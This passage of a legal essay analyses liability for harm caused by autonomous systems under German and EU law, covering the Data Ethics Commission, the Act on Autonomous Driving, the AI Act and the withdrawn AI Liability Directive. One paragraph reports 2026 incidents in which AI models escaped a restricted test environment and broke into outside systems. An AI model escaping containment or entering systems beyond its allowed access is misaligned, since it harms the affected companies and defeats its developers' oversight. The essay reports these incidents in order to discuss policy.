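The cases are limited evidence that the law leaves victims unpaid. In the K1 lawsuit, an investor demanded compensation, but Beckers and Teubner do not report a judgment refusing it. Both financial cases involve lost money, where the gap is easiest to find, and none of the cases involves the kind of physical injury that Heckmann mainly discusses. The EU's new product liability rules, adopted after the 2024 book went to press, have made it harder to defend the claim that nobody pays for injuries, but they change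 nothing for lost investments.

### The Data Ethics Commission's answer

The German government's Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) took a position on both the e-person and helper liability in October 2019. Heckmann was one of its sixteen members and Wendehorst one of its two chairs. The president of the Federation of German Industries and the head of the federation of consumer organisations also sat on the commission. Its recommendations are a joint position, so they cannot be taken as Heckmann's own answer, which his study does not give.

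The commission advised against pursuing the e-person any further. It considered the idea ethically indefensible if it rests on an analogy between humans and machines, and thought it would solve no problems if it is merely a new type of company. Wendehorst wrote something similar under her own name a few months later. The commission's argument concerns machines that would themselves be liable, so it is not a direct answer to Teubner, who wants the principal to pay.

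The commission reached much the same practical result as Teubner on liability for helpers, but through different reasoning. It called for harm done by autonomous systems to be attributed to those who use them, on the model of the rules on human helpers, particularly section 278. For example, a bank that uses an autonomous system to check creditworthiness should be at least as liable to its customer as if it had used a human employee. Wendehorst also thinks the better arguments favour applying the helper rules by analogy. Neither the commission nor Wendehorst thinks the software needs to be given legal capacity first.

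Suppose a bank's software confuses a customer with a debtor of the same name, and the customer has to take out a loan elsewhere that costs 4,000 euros more. On the prevailing view as Wendehorst describes it, the customer gets nothing if the bank chose, used and monitored the software properly. Under the commission's rule, the bank owes the 4,000 euros if it would have been liable for a clerk who made the same mistake. The comparison with a clerk is harder when software makes a mistake no clerk would make, or misses something no clerk could have noticed. The words "at least" suggest that the commission was prepared to go beyond the human standard, but it did not specify how far in its recommendation.

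The rule would also do little for the pedestrian, because section 278 applies between parties who already have a legal relationship, such as a bank and its customer. For strangers, section 831 of the Civil Code applies, and an employer can avoid liability under it by showing that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. The injured stranger can still sue the employee, but there is no employee to sue when the factory uses a robot.

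The commission did not expect helper liability to be enough. It recommended a comprehensive review of liability law that should not focus only on features such as machine learning. Besides updated product liability rules, it thought Germany would very likely need selective changes to fault liability, new cases of strict liability, or both. In its view, the products and services these covered should depend largely on how much harm a system could do.

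## What Heckmann asks of the state

The Data Ethics Commission wanted lawmakers to review all of liability law, but Heckmann asks for much less in the studies for the vbw. Most of the rules he wants from the state concern how people build, approve and supervise machines, and these affect only indirectly who pays for an accident. The state also uses automated systems itself, in which case it may have to pay.

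### "Robot laws" and the 2017 outlook

In the foreword to the 2017 study, Brossardt wrote that special "robot laws" were unnecessary for the time being. He presented the study as confirming what the Zukunftsrat, an advisory council of Bavarian business, had recommended the same year. He made exceptions for network operators' liability for outages and certain questions of IT security law.

The study's outlook supports the exception for IT security. Heckmann and Schmid call this area of law a patchwork ("Flickenteppich") and say that it lacks rules specific to automation in places. In 2021, Heckmann still found no comprehensive IT security law in Germany. The IT security acts of 2015 and 2021 mainly bind operators of critical infrastructure. For others, usually only Article 32 of the EU's data protection regulation applies, and it sets rough targets. If a hacker takes over a firm's robot, the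 firm is negligent only if its security fell short of what a court expects, and vague rules make that hard to know in advance. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 has since set security requirements for products with digital components.

The exception for network operators has less support. The outlook does not mention them, and in the liability chapter Heckmann and Schmid treat an outage mainly as a matter for the contract with the telecoms company and do not call for a statute. A rule might still be useful. If a drone crashes because the mobile network fails, its keeper has to compensate the injured pedestrian, but the contract may exclude any claim against the network operator.

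Brossardt also left out a condition. Heckmann and Schmid considered existing liability law sufficient as long as self-learning systems can act only within their given programming, so that their behaviour can be traced to a person and that person or their organisation can be made to pay. In the closing chapter of the 2021 edition, Heckmann kept the general finding that existing law answers most of the new questions, but no longer said that liability law in particular was sufficient. By then he was describing behaviour that even developers cannot explain, and the condition had become harder to defend.

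### Who does what under the Act on Autonomous Driving

Heckmann's main example of useful legislation is the Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since 28 July 2021. A 2017 reform had regulated how people may use cars with automated functions. The 2021 Act adds technical requirements for the vehicles and a procedure for approving them.

These vehicles are closer to level four than to level five on Heckmann's scale, so they are not autonomous in his sense. They may drive themselves only in an approved operating area, such as a stretch of motorway, a factory site or the route between a railway station and a rehabilitation clinic, and a human must be available as technical supervisor.

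Heckmann gives the manufacturer the most prominent role. It has to build a vehicle that can handle the driving in its operating area, obey traffic rules, detect its own faults and keep a secure radio link to the supervisor. When the vehicle reaches its limits, it must put itself into a "minimal-risk state", in which other people are as safe as possible in that traffic situation. The manufacturer also has to program it for unavoidable accidents, without weighing one life against another. Heckmann concludes that many decisions a driver would make on the road are now made earlier, during design.

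The keeper has to maintain the vehicle and either carry out the technical supervisor's tasks or make sure that someone else does. These tasks include approving manoeuvres, switching off the autonomous function and assessing whether the vehicle is working properly.

Suppose a driverless shuttle on the clinic route finds a lorry blocking its lane. It cannot pass without crossing a solid line, so it stops and contacts the supervisor, who approves a manoeuvre around the lorry. The shuttle then hits an oncoming cyclist. The keeper's insurer has to compensate the cyclist, as with any other car. The supervisor is also liable if the cyclist can prove, for instance, that the supervisor gave approval without checking the camera images. If the sensors failed to detect the cyclist, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

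The Act thus changes little about who pays the victim, but the duties it imposes help a court decide who was careless. It also applies the higher liability caps for highly and fully automated cars to the new vehicles. Heckmann cites the legal scholars Schrader, who criticises lawmakers for doing nothing more about liability, and Lutz, who thinks no change is necessary. He does not side with either.

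Heckmann's overall verdict on the Act is favourable. He credits Germany with a pioneering role but calls the Act only an intermediate step. In 2021, lawyers were still asking what qualifications a supervisor needs and what happens if the supervisor is unavailable. Heckmann also wanted to see whether manufacturers, IT experts, supervisors and vehicles would work together in practice. He expected the authorities to permit autonomous driving in small steps to test its effects. The Act provides for an evaluation between 2024 and 2030.

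Legislating for one kind of machine at a time suits Heckmann's preference for reflection over rethinking, because it leaves the rest of the law alone. It works well for cars, where strict liability already protected the victim. A similar law for factory robots would set rules for how firms supervise them, but an injured bystander would still have to prove carelessness or a defect.

### The AI Act

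Unlike Brossardt, Heckmann does not accuse the EU of overreach in his chapter on the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act. He expresses scepticism about the need for the law only once, by putting the word "supposed" (vermeintlich) in brackets before his mention of the gap the EU wanted to close.

The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. For high-risk systems, it required risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Chatbots and some other systems only had to meet transparency rules, and minimal-risk systems had no new duties.

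Heckmann welcomed this gradation. He reported the criticism that the definition of AI was so broad that it covered almost any computer program, but he liked that it did not depend on one technology and that the Commission could update it. He also praised the "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms can test AI for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. He wrote that their success will depend on the funding and resources that member states provide.

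Heckmann criticizes the draft for leaving out liability, which he calls a central legal challenge in the use of autonomous systems. This criticism does not quite fit the claim that existing law can answer most questions, because if existing law could also answer those about liability, the omission would hardly matter.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, keeping the risk-based approach and still providing no right to compensation. It then postponed some of the most important duties. In May 2026, Parliament and Council agreed to soften certain rules for industry and delay them considerably (Köver 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*). The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027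 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as credit checks and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, July 2026, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force").

The delay also affects victims, even though the AI Act does not compensate them. If a bank's software confuses a customer with a debtor of the same name, the customer will find the mistake easier to prove if the system has to keep logs. Under the new timetable, the Act does not require those logs until December 2027.

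### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A year after Heckmann's study, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to cover liability, which was missing from the AI Act. The Commission argued that national liability rules, especially those based on fault, were unsuitable for claims about harm caused by AI.

The European Commission (2022) described two main measures. Under a "presumption of causality", victims would not have to explain in detail how a particular mistake led to the damage. Victims in cases involving high-risk AI would also gain access to evidence that companies hold.

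The proposal kept fault as the basis of liability despite the criticism of fault-based rules. cep, a German think tank on European policy, contrasted this with product liability. It also noted that member states could keep or introduce rules more favourable to claimants, and that the directive would not cover systems that only supplied information for a decision. The directive would therefore not have covered a bank whose clerk refused a loan after reading the software's assessment, but it might have covered the bank if the software refused the loan itself.

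The directive would sometimes have helped the pedestrian injured by the factory robot. If the factory had skipped its maintenance, the pedestrian would not have had to explain how that made the robot throw the metal part. But the pedestrian would still have received nothing from the factory if it had been careful.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela later gave another reason, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight (quoted in Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

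### Wait or legislate early?

By September 2026, the EU was reportedly discussing AI liability again, according to heise online's *Schäden durch KI* (2026), which noted that critics had called the old draft premature. Several incidents had revived the subject. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

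Supporters of waiting argue that Europe already has rules it has barely tried. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari described the Act as a full rulebook and warned that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Síkela also pointed to the new product liability directive. Brossardt argued more generally in 2017 that lawmakers should first establish what existing law can do.

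Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that fines punish companies but do not compensate victims. This answers Virkkunen and Kokalari well, because an Act without a right to compensation cannot replace liability rules, however well authorities enforce it. Other Social Democrats and Greens also want a new law. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development, Stanciuc reports. The dispute does not strictly follow party lines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the same parliamentary group as Kokalari, complains that the EU has neglected AI liability.

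The test incidents show why van Sparrentak mentions testing. Uuk notes that the AI Act generally exempts tests before a model's release. Under the product liability directive, a manufacturer is also not liable for a product it has not yet put on the market or into service. If an unreleased model damaged a German firm's servers, the firm would probably have to prove under section 823 that the developer was careless. The 2022 proposal would have made it easier to link a mistake to the damage, but the firm would still have had to establish the mistake. Reviving the proposal unchanged would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

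Waiting is reasonable for manufacturers' liability, because claimants are about to gain new presumptions and rights to evidence, and lawmakers can see how courts apply them. No comparable reform is under way for firms that only use a robot, so lawmakers have no new rules to observe. If they want to protect the pedestrian in those cases, they have to decide whether the firm should pay even when it is not at fault. Germany could decide that without the EU, and the Data Ethics Commission had already suggested considering new cases of strict liability. Heckmann's chapter on the AI Act contains no such suggestion.

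### When the state uses the system

Public authorities need a legal basis before they interfere with people's rights, while companies can often rely on a contract or consent. This helps explain why Heckmann, a public lawyer, asks for new legislation more readily when the state uses AI. In the 2021 study, he gives the example of a university that replaces exam invigilators with an AI system such as Proctorio to monitor remote exams. He argues that this intrudes on candidates' privacy and therefore requires a legal basis. Bavaria created one in September 2020 with an ordinance on remote exams, which Heckmann describes as the first in Germany to cover AI in automated video supervision. The ordinance came from the TUM Center for Digital Public Services, which Heckmann directs.

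The AI Act also applies to public bodies. Heckmann lists education, access to public services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice among the draft's high-risk fields. Human oversight is one of the requirements in all of them.

Heckmann has since turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. His bidt profile page lists a talk on whether such agents in public administration are a Kafkaesque development and another on how much human involvement a legal procedure needs, but his answers are not clear from the titles.

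Even when the state has a legal basis for using a system, it may be liable for the system's mistakes. Suppose the exam software wrongly reports a student for cheating. The university fails the student, who loses a job offer and 15,000 euros in pay before the mistake is discovered. Under section 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the Basic Law, the public body must compensate the student if an official intentionally or carelessly breached a duty owed to the student. Unlike section 823(1), this also covers purely financial losses. The student must normally have challenged the exam result first.

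If an examiner confirmed the report without watching the recording, the student has a good claim. If the examiner checked it carefully and could not have spotted the mistake, no official was careless, so the claim probably fails. The student is then in much the same position as the pedestrian injured by a carefully run factory robot.

German law has imposed stricter rules on the state before. In 2017, Heckmann and Schmid cited section 8 of the Federal Data Protection Act then in force, which made public bodies liable for unlawful automated data processing regardless of fault. Since 2018, the EU's data protection regulation has generally subjected them only to a milder rule of presumed fault.

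The State Liability Act of 1981 went further. When a technical device exercised public power in place of a person, the Act treated its failure as a breach of duty if the same failure by a person would have been one. The Data Ethics Commission later proposed much the same comparison for a bank that replaces a clerk with software. Under such a rule, the student would not need to identify a careless examiner if a human invigilator would have breached a duty by making the same false report. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the Act in 1982 because the federation had no power to pass it. The federation gained that power through a constitutional amendment in 1994 but has not passed a replacement.
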